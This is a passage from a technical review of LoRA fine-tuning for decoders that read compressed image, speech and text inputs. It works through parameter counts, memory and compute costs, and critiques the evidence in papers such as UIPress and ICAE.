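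The side effects on text-only tasks vary widely. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to locate items in screenshots, with LoRA on queries and values, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems without images. Accuracy fell from 25.55% to 24.79%, a difference of ten problems, which could be chance. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, taught three decoders to read 3D point clouds, with LoRA on all linear layers. On the same test, Qwen3.5-9B stayed at 92.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.0% to 0.6% because it could no longer write coherent answers to open-ended questions. The algebra shows where side effects can start but gives little indication of their size. Applying the update only at image positions would leave the model's outputs on text-only prompts unchanged.

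### Why queries and values?

The choice of the query and value projections goes back to the original LoRA experiments on text. Hu and colleagues adapted different sets of attention projections in GPT-3, keeping the number of trainable parameters at 18 million. Adapting queries and values gave 73.7% on WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into SQL, against 71.4% for queries and keys. They concluded that queries and values were the best choice overall. However, adapting all four projections gave the same 73.7% on WikiSQL and did slightly better on MultiNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another (91.7% against 91.3%). These results are better evidence for including the values than for choosing this particular pair.

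Later results also point to the values. Luo and colleagues compared three placements on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by testing how often the model found the right spot on a screenshot of professional software. The table gives accuracy in percent at two image resolutions.

| LoRA on | About 4,200 image tokens | About 1,700 image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.4 | 9.1 |
| Values | 35.3 | 19.5 |
| Queries and values | 37.2 | 20.5 |
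| All four projections | 34.8 | 21.5 |

Adapting the values alone achieves about nine-tenths of the gain from adapting both. The remaining differences between placements amount to about 3 to 14 of the 581 test screenshots, so their ranking is uncertain. No run applied standard LoRA to the queries alone, which might have done nearly as well.

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, trained LoRA on the queries, keys and values of a small text model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then switched off one projection's update at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top prediction changed. The update to the values accounted for about 46% of the total effect, and the updates to the queries and keys for about 27% each. These were text tasks, so the split may be different for compressed images.

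### What a change to the decoder can't recover

LoRA changes how the decoder uses soft tokens but not what they contain. Suppose two screenshots differ only in one digit of a price, and the compressor turns both into exactly the same 256 vectors. Whatever its weights, the decoder receives identical input and gives the same answer to both. Lin, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?*, turn this into a limit on accuracy. For a fixed question $q$, sort a set of images $I$ into groups $C$ whose compressed representations are identical, and let $y(I,q)$ be the right answer for an image. The best possible decoder then has accuracy

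$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{C}\max_{y}\left|\{I\in C : y(I,q)=y\}\right|$$

In other words, it can do no better than choose the most common right answer within each group.

Changing the compressor can raise this limit without adding any tokens. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the input is two bits, the compressor keeps one number, and the question asks for the second bit. If the compressor keeps the first bit, no decoder can do better than guessing. Keeping the second bit instead lets a decoder always answer correctly, though it would then fail on questions about the first.

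The argument is a proof that applies only when two different images produce identical lists of real numbers, which will rarely happen. The lists may instead differ so slightly that training never finds a way to use the difference, and the proof doesn't cover that case. But it does mean that an improvement from training a compressor and LoRA together can come from better soft tokens, better use of them, or both.

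### How UIPress works

Dai and colleagues built UIPress to turn a screenshot of a webpage into HTML and CSS code that reproduces it. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which can already read images, so LoRA only has to adapt the decoder to a compressed form of a familiar input. The frozen vision encoder produces about 6,700 vectors for a typical page, and the compressor reduces them to 256 in four steps:

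1. Two convolution blocks each halve the height and width of the grid of vectors, which leaves about a sixteenth as many.
2. A separate detector finds the elements of the page. The compressor multiplies vectors under text and buttons by 1, those under icons and input fields by 0.5 and those in the background by 0.2.
3. Average pooling reduces the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors, whatever the size of the page.
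4. One transformer layer lets the 256 vectors exchange information, since pooling has mixed together neighbouring parts of the page.

Dai and colleagues apply LoRA with rank 16 and $\alpha = 32$ to the query and value projections in every decoder layer. They expect the query update to redirect attention among tokens that now cover larger regions, and the value update to extract information from vectors the decoder hasn't seen before. This is consistent with how attention is computed, but they didn't test the two updates separately.

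The compressor and LoRA were trained together for 20 epochs on 50,000 pairs from WebSight, a collection of synthetic webpages with their code. The loss was computed only on the code. The learning rate started at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for the compressor and at a tenth of that for LoRA, so that the new compressor could change quickly while the decoder changed slowly.

Each score is the cosine similarity between CLIP vectors of the original screenshot and the page rendered from the generated code. CLIP is a vision network whose vectors capture the general appearance of an image, so a page can score well with the right layout and colours even if much of its text is wrong. The scores below are averages over 50 real webpages.

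| System | Soft tokens | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged | 6,517 | 0.7563 |
| LoRA without the compressor | 6,517 | 0.7610 |
| Compressor without LoRA | 256 | 0.7046 |
| Compressor and LoRA | 256 | 0.8127 |

LoRA adds 0.005 to the score with uncompressed tokens and 0.108 with compressed ones. If the effects of the compressor and LoRA added up, the full system would score 0.709, which is 0.103 below its actual score. Lin and colleagues propose measuring the interaction as this difference, by subtracting the two single changes from the combined one. On its face, this is strong evidence that LoRA helps by teaching the decoder to read compressed tokens, and not just by teaching it to write webpages.

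### Weaknesses in the UIPress evidence

Dai and colleagues don't say how they obtained the score without LoRA, which limits what the ablation shows. They may have trained a compressor for the frozen decoder, or they may have trained the compressor and LoRA together and then removed LoRA. In the second case, the compressor's output would suit the decoder with LoRA, not the frozen one. After one pass through the data, the full system scored 0.7232, already above the 0.7046 of the version without LoRA.

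Iskandar and colleagues trained one projector alone and another jointly with LoRA, then tested the second with LoRA removed. It generally scored lower than it did with LoRA, and also lower than the projector trained alone. Removing LoRA after joint training therefore exaggerates how much the decoder needed it. If the UIPress score of 0.7046 was measured this way, a compressor trained for the frozen decoder might have scored considerably higher.

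LoRA brought no general advantage in Iskandar and colleagues' experiments. When each method had 16 hours on one GPU, the projector alone usually matched or beat LoRA at recognising 3D objects, partly because it trained about twice as fast. With equal numbers of training examples, the projector alone did better on one test set and worse on the other. Iskandar and colleagues tuned the projector's learning rate for each configuration but not LoRA's, and Llama's collapse on ordinary text suggests that its LoRA training went badly. Their point clouds also became 513 soft tokens without heavy compression, so the decoder may have had less to adapt to. For compressed images, *Language-Guided Token Compression with Reinforcement Learning in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the decoder clearly beats leaving it frozen when LLaVA-1.5 receives 192 image tokens, which agrees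 with UIPress.

The comparison with the unchanged model has other problems. Dai and colleagues describe the improvement as "+7.5% absolute", but the score rises by 0.056, which is a relative gain of 7.5%. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.786–0.838 for UIPress and 0.710–0.794 for the baseline, overlap slightly. The difference could still be real, especially as both systems processed the same pages, but the paper doesn't report the page-by-page comparison that would settle this.

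Dai and colleagues report results on the same 50 pages they used to choose the best checkpoint, which came from the 17th of 20 passes. They set aside another 435 pages for a final evaluation but report no scores on them. Choosing the checkpoint this way probably had little effect on the result, since the next three passes scored between 0.807 and 0.812. But they also compared token counts and compressor designs on the same 50 pages, which gave them more chances to fit their choices to those pages.

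The larger problem is that UIPress was trained on 50,000 examples of the task, while the unchanged model had no training on it. LoRA without the compressor is the fairer baseline, and UIPress still beats it by 0.052. But it is odd that so much training on writing webpages improved the uncompressed model by only 0.005, and Dai and colleagues don't describe how they trained that version. They suggest that compression helps by removing irrelevant detail. One result gives this some support: shrinking the screenshots to about 845 tokens raised the unchanged model's score to 0.7768. UIPress beats this by 0.036, with more overlap between the confidence intervals.

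In a second test on 100 synthetic pages, UIPress scored 0.872 against 0.845 for the unchanged model. Dai and colleagues present this as evidence of generalisation, but the pages come from WebSight, the source of the training data. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The time to generate a page with 256 tokens is 90.4 seconds in one table and 52.5 in another, and the scores by type of page average 0.809 instead of 0.813.

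Apart from speed and memory, UIPress measures only the CLIP score. It doesn't test the adapted model on other questions about images, on plain text or on harmful requests, so it provides no evidence for or against side effects. It also has no blind control, so it isn't clear what score a typical-looking webpage would get if it were generated without any information from the screenshot.

### Compressed speech and a better control

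Speech offers a cleaner test of whether LoRA itself is responsible for the gains. The 2023 system of Wu and colleagues is an early example of compressing an input and adapting the decoder to it. A small network predicts which piece of text each short stretch of audio belongs to, and the compressor averages neighbouring stretches that have the same prediction. The system gained about 1.5 BLEU points in the stage that added LoRA to all four attention projections.

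Improving the compressor raised the score by 1.5 points, as much as LoRA did. An earlier version discarded stretches of audio with no predicted text and scored 22.5, while averaging those stretches instead scored 24.0. This difference is consistent with the discarded audio containing information that the decoder could not recover. The gain from LoRA is harder to interpret because the audio encoder kept training alongside it.

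In *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR*, Mu, Shao and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison. They connected Whisper-medium's encoder to Qwen2.5-7B and trained the system to transcribe Chinese speech. Training only the projector on 10,000 hours of speech left 17.8% of characters wrong. Training the projector and then adding LoRA reduced this to 13.9%, with only 2,000 hours of speech and less than a third of the computation. Longer training therefore can't explain LoRA's advantage here, but the gain may not come from attention alone, because the LoRA also covered the MLPs.

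They also tried fine-tuning the speech encoder by itself before connecting it to the decoder. The table gives the percentage of incorrect characters, averaged over two test sets, with 10,000 hours of speech.

| Speech encoder | Projector only | Projector, then LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.8 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuned first | 9.9 | 8.3 |

A better encoder with a frozen decoder beat the original encoder with LoRA and took slightly less computation in total. LoRA still helped with the better encoder, but by 1.6 points instead of 6.5. When the input is poor, much of LoRA's effect seems to be making up for faults that are better fixed before the decoder.

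### When LoRA makes training unstable

The same pattern appears in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling* (Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke, 2025). Slot filling means extracting labelled details from speech, such as the date or amount a caller mentions. Hacioglu and colleagues connected a speech encoder to Llama 3.2 1B through four different projectors, each of which reduced the number of vectors by a factor of eight. They trained each projector first with the decoder frozen, then in a new run with rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers. The scores are F1, which combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of correct details that the system found, on a scale of 0 to 100.

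| Projector | Decoder frozen | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Linear | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| Two-layer MLP | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Two-layer transformer | 74.2 | 55.0 |

LoRA helped most with the weakest projector. With the strongest projector, training diverged. The loss jumped sharply early on, and the final score was much worse. Lowering the learning rate brought the score back to 72.4, and raising the rate more gradually at the start brought it to 74.8. Hacioglu and colleagues report single runs and saw scores vary by about 2 points between runs and checkpoints, so even the score of 74.8 doesn't show that LoRA improved on the frozen decoder.

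Part of the gain for the other projectors must come from learning the task itself, because Llama scored only 8.2 without fine-tuning even when it received the transcripts as text. Fine-tuning on text raised this to 91.6. To separate learning the task from learning to read soft tokens, one could fine-tune the decoder on transcripts first and then measure how much further LoRA improves its score with soft tokens.

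### Training in stages

When the projector and LoRA are trained together from scratch, the projector's output is close to random at first, so LoRA begins adapting the decoder to vectors that will soon change. The loss can also fall if the decoder learns to produce typical answers and ignore the soft tokens. The usual remedy is to train the projector first and add LoRA once the soft tokens carry some meaning.

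Hacioglu and colleagues tried three versions of this with the two-layer MLP, which had scored 76.8 in joint training:

- Fine-tuning the speech encoder and the decoder separately on their own tasks, then training the projector and LoRA together, gave 78.0.
- Training the projector so that the decoder continues a spoken passage as it would continue the transcript, then adding LoRA, gave 78.1.
- Training the projector on transcription, then adding LoRA, gave 79.2.

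All three came out ahead, and they also converged faster, but the gains are about the size of the variation between runs.

The first stage can be short. When Mu and colleagues stopped it early, total computation fell by 42% and the final error rate was essentially the same. Adding a last stage that trained the encoder, projector and LoRA together raised the share of wrong characters from 8.3% to 10.4%.

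Separate learning rates can serve some of the same purpose as training in stages. UIPress has no stages, but its compressor has a learning rate ten times as high as LoRA's. The speech system in *NAVER LABS System Re-implementation for the IWSLT 2026 Instruction-Following Task* (2026) trains the projector on speech with the decoder frozen, then LoRA on text alone, and finally both together, with a learning rate for LoRA 30 times as high as the projector's. The two systems probably favor different parts because the UIPress compressor starts from random weights and has the most to learn, while the speech projector has already finished its main training before it is trained together with LoRA. In that last stage, the speech system also follows every batch of speech translation or spoken questions with a matching batch of text, to keep the decoder from forgetting how to handle written input.

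## How many parameters does this take, and how much can they hold?

The LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ have $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ entries, so the number of trainable parameters per adapted matrix is

$$r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$$

Retraining a full matrix means training all $d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}$ of its entries, while LoRA at rank $r$ trains $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters. For a square matrix of width $d$, that is a fraction $2r/d$ of the full count, so LoRA trains no fewer parameters once the rank reaches half the width. Readers who know the rank and the shapes of the adapted matrices can use the LoRA formula to check a published total.

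### Checking the UIPress numbers

Dai and colleagues report 7.7 million LoRA parameters for UIPress, with rank 16 on the query and value projections of Qwen3-VL-8B. These two projections have different shapes because several query heads share one key head and one value head. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 32 query heads and 8 key–value heads for the text model that Qwen3-VL-8B builds on. Each head is 128 wide, according to a Hugging Face configuration file for a model derived from Qwen3-VL-8B, so a query has 4,096 entries and a value has 1,024.

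| Matrix | Input width | Output width | LoRA parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| MLP, two widening matrices | 4,096 | 12,288 | 262,144 each |
| MLP, narrowing matrix | 12,288 | 4,096 | 262,144 |

Adapting the queries and values together takes 212,992 parameters per layer. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), a study of how such models read text in images, lists 36 layers for Qwen3-VL-8B, which gives 7.67 million parameters and matches the reported total. Dai and colleagues say the decoder has 32 layers, but this is wrong, as it would give only 6.8 million. Adapting every matrix in the table at the same rank would take 43.6 million parameters, almost two thirds of them in the MLPs.

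Dai and colleagues report about 14 million parameters for the compressor, which is harder to explain. Each of its two convolution blocks contains a matrix that mixes all channels, with $D^2$ weights at width $D$. Its transformer layer has about $8D^2$ weights, half in the attention and half in the MLP, so the total is roughly $10D^2$. At the decoder's width of 4,096, the two convolution matrices alone would have 33.6 million weights, and the whole compressor would have about 168 million.

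A compressor with 14 million parameters would have a width of about 1,180, close to the 1,152 of Qwen3-VL's vision encoder. Perhaps the compressor works on the encoder's vectors before they are widened for the decoder. However, Dai and colleagues describe its output as directly compatible with the decoder and mention no later step that widens it. If the compressor works at width 4,096, the system adds about 2% to the size of the decoder, not the reported 0.26%, and LoRA accounts for 4% of the trained parameters.

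### A low rank can still mean a large adapter

According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), the speech adapter in Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal has 460 million parameters. It has rank 320 and covers all attention and MLP layers of a decoder with 3.8 billion parameters. The adapter is 12% of the decoder's size and has 60 times as many parameters as the UIPress adapter.

The decoder has 32 layers and a width of 3,072, with 24 query heads and 8 key–value heads. The reported total fits if the MLP is 8,192 wide and the software stores some matrices jointly: queries, keys and values as one matrix, and the two widening matrices of the MLP as another. The number of parameters per layer is then

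$$320\,\big[(3072+5120)+(3072+3072)+(3072+16384)+(8192+3072)\big] = 14{,}417{,}920$$

and 32 layers give 461 million. Storing the matrices separately would give 556 million, because the queries, keys and values would each need their own $A$ instead of sharing one. The rank and the list of adapted layers are therefore not quite enough to determine the size of an adapter.

Phi-4-Multimodal also has a vision adapter with 370 million parameters, the number the same layout would have at rank 256. Together, the two adapters have 22% as many parameters as the decoder. Microsoft applies each adapter only to matching kinds of input, so even large adapters don't change how the model handles plain text.

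Reading speech may not require such a high rank. Wu and colleagues used rank 2 in their 2023 speech system, and Hu and colleagues found that higher ranks hardly helped on text. With LoRA on queries and values, GPT-3 scored 73.4% on WikiSQL at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. But Hu and colleagues warned that a small rank might not be enough for a task in a language the model had not been trained on, and sound is arguably further from text than a foreign language. The amount of data also matters. Microsoft trained the speech adapter on about 100 million weighted examples covering transcription, translation, summaries and questions, while Wu and colleagues worked mainly on translation.

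A very low rank can be enough when the model already has most of the skill. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. They used rank-1 LoRA on all layers, which added less than 0.03% to the model's parameter count. On three tests, this achieved 73–90% of the improvement that full retraining did.

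### How many bits can an adapter store?

A count of parameters doesn't show how much an adapter can learn. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this in bits by training adapters to memorise random tokens. Each sequence has 64 tokens drawn evenly from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and the sequence carries 704. A model that gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$ can be used to compress it to $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so any saving below 704 bits must come from memory:

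$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; 704 + \log_2 p(x)\big)$$

For example, if the trained model needs 200 bits to encode a sequence, it has stored 504 bits. Tan and colleagues add up the stored bits over the training set and repeat the experiment with more sequences until the total stops growing. The table shows results for a decoder with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps.

| Trained part | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
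|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLPs, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Soft prompt of 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

With the same number of parameters, LoRA on the MLPs stores 1.5 times as much as LoRA on attention and 16 times as much as a soft prompt. The soft-prompt result comes from a single run and applies only to fixed prompts, not to soft tokens that change with each image.

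The gap between MLPs and attention was larger in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where LoRA on the MLPs stored 2.27 bits per parameter and LoRA on attention stored 0.53. When the learning rate was tripled, the MLP adapter stored almost the same amount, but the attention adapter stored nothing. Some of the gap may therefore come from training difficulties, and Tan and colleagues say other optimiser settings might narrow it. These runs were also short, at 16,000 steps.

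Tan and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference arises because an MLP adapter changes the vector at a position directly, while an attention adapter can act only through attention weights and averages over earlier positions. The pretrained weights also seem to contribute. When the researchers replaced the small pretrained decoder with a random one and let training adjust the scale of its output, the attention adapter stored 31% more and the MLP adapter at most 7% more.

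At 2.03 bits per parameter, UIPress's LoRA could store about 15.6 million bits (2 megabytes), or about 310 bits for each of its 50,000 training pages. At 0.53 bits per parameter, it could store about 80 bits per page. A common estimate, which John Schulman uses in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), is that text carries about one bit per token. Dai and colleagues say that a webpage takes 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of code, so the LoRA probably couldn't memorise its training pages even if it did nothing else. The estimate is loose, since synthetic pages repeat a lot of code and may carry less than a bit per token. Tan and colleagues also tested nothing larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and they describe their results as lower bounds.

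The same estimate gives the Phi-4 speech adapter room for well over 100 megabytes.

### Attention or MLPs?

If MLP adapters store more, they might also learn more useful things. Thinking Machines, an AI company, compared the two placements by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on text. LoRA on attention alone (rank 256, about 250 million parameters) did clearly worse than LoRA on the MLPs alone (rank 128, about 240 million). Adding attention LoRA to MLP LoRA did not improve the results further. The researchers found the same pattern on a small dataset, where storage should not have been a constraint, and in reinforcement learning, which requires very little storage.

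So limited storage can't be the whole explanation. Thinking Machines suggests that early in fine-tuning, a model's behaviour changes mostly through the layers with the most parameters, which are usually the MLPs. If so, LoRA resembles full retraining only if it covers those layers.

Ward and colleagues also found that the MLP part of their adapter mattered more than the attention part. Without the attention part, the model still did better than the original model. Without the MLP part, it did badly on all three tests and fell below the original on one. But the two parts were trained together, so these results show how much each part contributed to this particular adapter. The attention part might have learned to do more if it had been trained alone.

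In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo and colleagues applied LoRA only to queries, keys and values, yet they attribute 58% of its effect to MLP blocks and 42% to attention. The 58% passes through the frozen MLPs, which respond differently because the attention layers now send them different vectors, so it is not evidence for adapting the MLPs. A small change to attention can therefore make use of much of the computation the decoder already has.

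All of these comparisons used text. They are good evidence against adapting attention alone to teach a model new facts or a new way of reasoning, but reading soft tokens may be different. Luo and colleagues compared placements on screenshots, but only among attention projections, and Moumen and colleagues improved speech recognition with LoRA on attention alone. A comparison with an MLP adapter of the same size would settle the question, but neither study made one.

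### Does storage matter for reading?

An image adapter's weights are fixed before it processes a new image, so they only have to hold a general method for using soft tokens, and that method may be quite compact. Similarly, one set of weights in a transcription system has to work for every recording.

Tan and colleagues include a task that separates reading from storing. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B short personnel records in the prompt and asked for one field, such as an ID number. With rank-4 LoRA on all linear layers (2.2 million parameters), the model answered every question about new records correctly, so it didn't need the capacity to store each record. However, the records were ordinary text, which the model could presumably already read fairly well, so learning to read unfamiliar vectors may take more parameters.

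The experiment also shows that training on a reading task doesn't prevent memorisation. Some training questions asked for a code that appeared only in the answer, not in the prompt. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none of the codes, because it only reinforces answers the model itself produces, and the model rarely or never guessed a code. A speech adapter given supervised training on real phone calls might similarly memorise names or account numbers from the transcripts.

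Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, tested the opposite case, in which the adapter is used to store information. For each of 40 long documents, they trained a separate rank-16 adapter on questions and answers about the document, then asked new questions while removing more and more of the document from the model's working memory. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. When most of the document was available, the adapter raised the score little and sometimes lowered it. When the whole document was removed, the adapter raised the score by about 13 points on stories and 15 to 21 on medical records.

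These adapters were on the MLPs, where storage takes the fewest parameters, but they couldn't replace the document. They also worked better when the original model read the document without the adapter, which was turned on only for the answer. So an adapter trained to remember a text doesn't necessarily help a model read it, and low storage capacity is weak evidence that an attention adapter will read badly.

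Rank may be a more relevant limit than the number of bits a LoRA update can store. If a compressor puts useful information in 100 directions that the frozen value projection discards, a rank-16 update to that projection can recover at most 16 of them per layer. But different layers can recover different directions, and a compressor trained together with the update can learn to use fewer directions.

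### Memory and compute during training

The best-known savings from LoRA come from Hu and colleagues' work on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 on queries and values, it also cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The formula gives a similar file size. With $4 \times (12{,}288 + 12{,}288)$ parameters for each of two matrices in each of 96 layers, the total is 18.9 million parameters, or about 38 megabytes at two bytes each.

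Memory fell by only a factor of three because the frozen weights must still be kept in memory, and at two bytes each they take up 350 gigabytes. The saving comes from having fewer trainable parameters, each of which needs extra storage during training. The Adam optimiser stores two running averages per trainable parameter, and training also needs the gradient and often a more precise copy of the weight. With common number formats, this adds up to about 16 bytes per trainable parameter, including the weight itself, compared with 2 bytes for a frozen one.

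| Model and method | Frozen weights | Trainable weights, gradients and optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full retraining | none | 131 GB |
| Qwen3-8B, UIPress LoRA | 16 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Phi-4-Mini, speech LoRA | 7.6 GB | 7.4 GB |

These estimates leave out encoders, projectors and the intermediate results that training keeps for the backward pass. Those intermediate results can take a lot of memory when inputs are long. The UIPress LoRA itself needs almost no memory, but training the Phi-4 adapter takes about as much memory as holding the whole frozen decoder.

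Savings in compute are smaller. For a square matrix of width $N$, full retraining takes $N^2$ multiplications per token in the forward pass, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back to the layer's input, and $N^2$ to calculate the gradient of the weights. LoRA avoids the last of these but adds $6Nr$ for its own matrices. Thinking Machines derives the ratio

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

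This is 67% at width 4,096 and rank 16, and 88% at width 3,072 and rank 320. Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full retraining, so LoRA took about 25% less time for the same training.

By this count, training the projector alone should take almost as much computation per example as training it with low-rank LoRA, since both need the backward pass through the whole decoder. Yet Iskandar and colleagues' projector trained about twice as fast without LoRA. Part of the difference may be the time a GPU spends starting many small operations and moving data, which counts of multiplications leave out.

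Adapting fewer layers also saves parameters. *Mechanistic Insights* (Zuo et al.) identified the 8 most important of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B by switching off parts of each layer in the frozen model. LoRA on those 8 layers scored 59.1% on commonsense questions, compared with 56.9% for LoRA on all 28, and used 3.5 times fewer parameters. If the adapted layers are all near the end, training can also skip the backward pass through the earlier layers. This doesn't work when a projector is being trained too, because the gradient has to reach the soft tokens at the model's input.

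### The cost of long inputs

When an adapted model is in use, the length of the input usually matters more than the size of the adapter. A decoder keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) gives the cache size for Qwen3-8B as 73,728 numbers per token, which is 1,024 for keys and 1,024 for values in each of 36 layers. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 147 kilobytes.

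The 6,517 soft tokens of an uncompressed screenshot therefore need 0.96 gigabytes, while the 256 tokens from UIPress need 38 megabytes. The UIPress LoRA takes up 15 megabytes, as much as about 100 tokens, so an adapter that makes this compression possible saves more memory on the first image than it uses.

Speech produces long inputs too. Phi-4-Multimodal turns each minute of audio into 750 soft tokens, and its training includes recordings of up to 30 minutes, or 22,500 tokens. The keys and values for that many tokens take up about 3 gigabytes of memory, around three times as much as the speech adapter.

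Shorter inputs also save time, but mostly before the model starts writing. Dai and colleagues measured 384 milliseconds to the first token without compression and 42 with UIPress. Generating the whole page took 124 seconds without compression and 90 with UIPress, so the faster start accounts for only about 1% of the time saved. The smaller cache speeds up each later step slightly, but it can't explain the rest, because VisionZip, a training-free method that selects 256 of the original soft tokens, took 110 seconds with the same number of tokens. The most likely explanation is that UIPress wrote shorter code. For tasks with short answers, such as reading a number off a chart, the delay before the first token would make up much more of the total time.

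### Serving many adapters on one decoder

Separate adapters let one copy of the decoder serve many purposes. Hu and colleagues calculated that storing 100 versions of GPT-3 would take 354 gigabytes with one base model and 100 adapters, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. A server can also process requests for different adapters together, by computing the frozen part for all of them at once and adding each adapter's small contribution. Merged adapters lose this advantage because each merged model needs its own full set of weights.

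With thousands of adapters, a server spends much of its time moving them in and out of GPU memory. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Compress then Serve*, reduce this by compressing many adapters together. For a given weight matrix, they approximate the update from adapter $i$ as

$$B_iA_i \approx U\,\Sigma_i\,V^\top$$

Adapters in a group share the thin matrices $U$ and $V$, which stay in memory, so the server loads only the small matrix $\Sigma_i$ for each request. If $\Sigma_i$ is 64 × 64, it has 4,096 entries, compared with 131,072 for a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. In tests with more than 1,000 adapters for Mistral-7B, this made serving 1.6 times as fast and reached 80% of the speed of a single merged adapter. The approximation can be rough, since errors of around 60% in reconstructing the updates did not lower the models' performance.

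The method works best when the updates resemble each other. All of these adapters were for text tasks, and adapters for images and speech may have less in common. But a system usually needs only one or two of those, so it can keep them in memory anyway.

Switching adapters in the middle of a conversation is harder, because the KV cache contains keys and values computed with whichever adapter was active at the time, and a LoRA update in an early layer changes the keys and values in all later ones. For document adapters, experiments by Zuo and colleagues suggest letting the frozen model process the document and turning on the adapter only for the answer, so that all adapters can use the same cache. This is less suitable for an adapter that reads images, because its value update has to act on the soft tokens as they enter the cache. For such an adapter, the server would have to keep a separate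 cache or reprocess the conversation after every switch.

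## How much of a compressed input is read, and how much is guessed?

Text is a convenient input for testing how faithfully a decoder reads soft tokens, because researchers can ask the decoder to reproduce the original text and compare the two versions word by word. Much of this work aims to reduce the computation needed for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Replacing each document with a few soft tokens makes the prompt much shorter.

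### Training only the compressor

*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes ICAE, a system that uses two copies of the same language model. One copy, the compressor, has rank-128 LoRA on its query and value projections. It processes up to 512 tokens of text followed by 128 learned memory tokens, and its final vectors at those 128 positions become the soft tokens. The other copy, the decoder, stays frozen. Training adjusts the compressor until the decoder can reproduce or continue the text from the soft tokens alone. Researchers still use ICAE as a baseline, for example in *SeDeM* (2026) with Llama 3.2 models.

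With Llama-7B as the decoder, copies of ordinary 512-token passages scored 99.3 BLEU, which is nearly perfect. But for passages of about 500 tokens, the decoder typically reproduced only around 60% of the text before its first error. Many errors are harmless paraphrases, such as "The experimental evidence proves" for "The results prove". Another error in the same passage changed the meaning. The original stated that one learning method behaves similarly to another, but the copy read "behaves like us to the same extent".

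Good copying doesn't guarantee good answers either. Ge and colleagues trained the compressor further on questions about texts, with Llama-2-7B as the decoder. GPT-4 then compared Llama-2-7B's answers from soft tokens with its answers from the original text, and preferred those from the original in 45% of cases and those from soft tokens in 20%.

In *500xCompressor*, Li, Su and Collier (2024) also freeze the decoder, but give it the compressed tokens' keys and values at every layer instead of one vector per token. They tested it on abstracts of scientific papers published after the decoder's training data ended, so it could not have memorized them. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. With the full text, the decoder scored 55.9.

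| Tokens after compression | 500xCompressor | ICAE |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| 4 | 38.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 29.7 | 20.5 |

Using new abstracts rules out recall but not guessing, because a technical question often narrows down the possible answers. There is no blind control, so it isn't clear how much of the 29.7 score comes from the single compressed token.

Some wrong guesses sound right to anyone who doesn't know the subject. In one mathematical abstract, 500xCompressor turned "Kato complexes of logarithmic de Rham-Witt sheaves" into "Kato modules of logarithmic de Rham-Witt complexes". When asked about a field in the same abstract, ICAE answered "characteristic zero", though the abstract said the field had positive characteristic.

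### Training only a projector

*xRAG* (2024) describes a design that needs far fewer resources. Search systems already store one vector per document to find relevant ones, and a two-layer projector turns this vector into a single soft token that stands in for a document averaging 175 tokens. The search model and the decoder stay frozen.

This study does include a blind control. Averaged over its tests, Mistral-7B scored 36.5 with no document, 42.5 with xRAG and 43.6 with the full text. The soft token therefore provides 83% of the full document's benefit, but most of the total score comes from what the model already knew.

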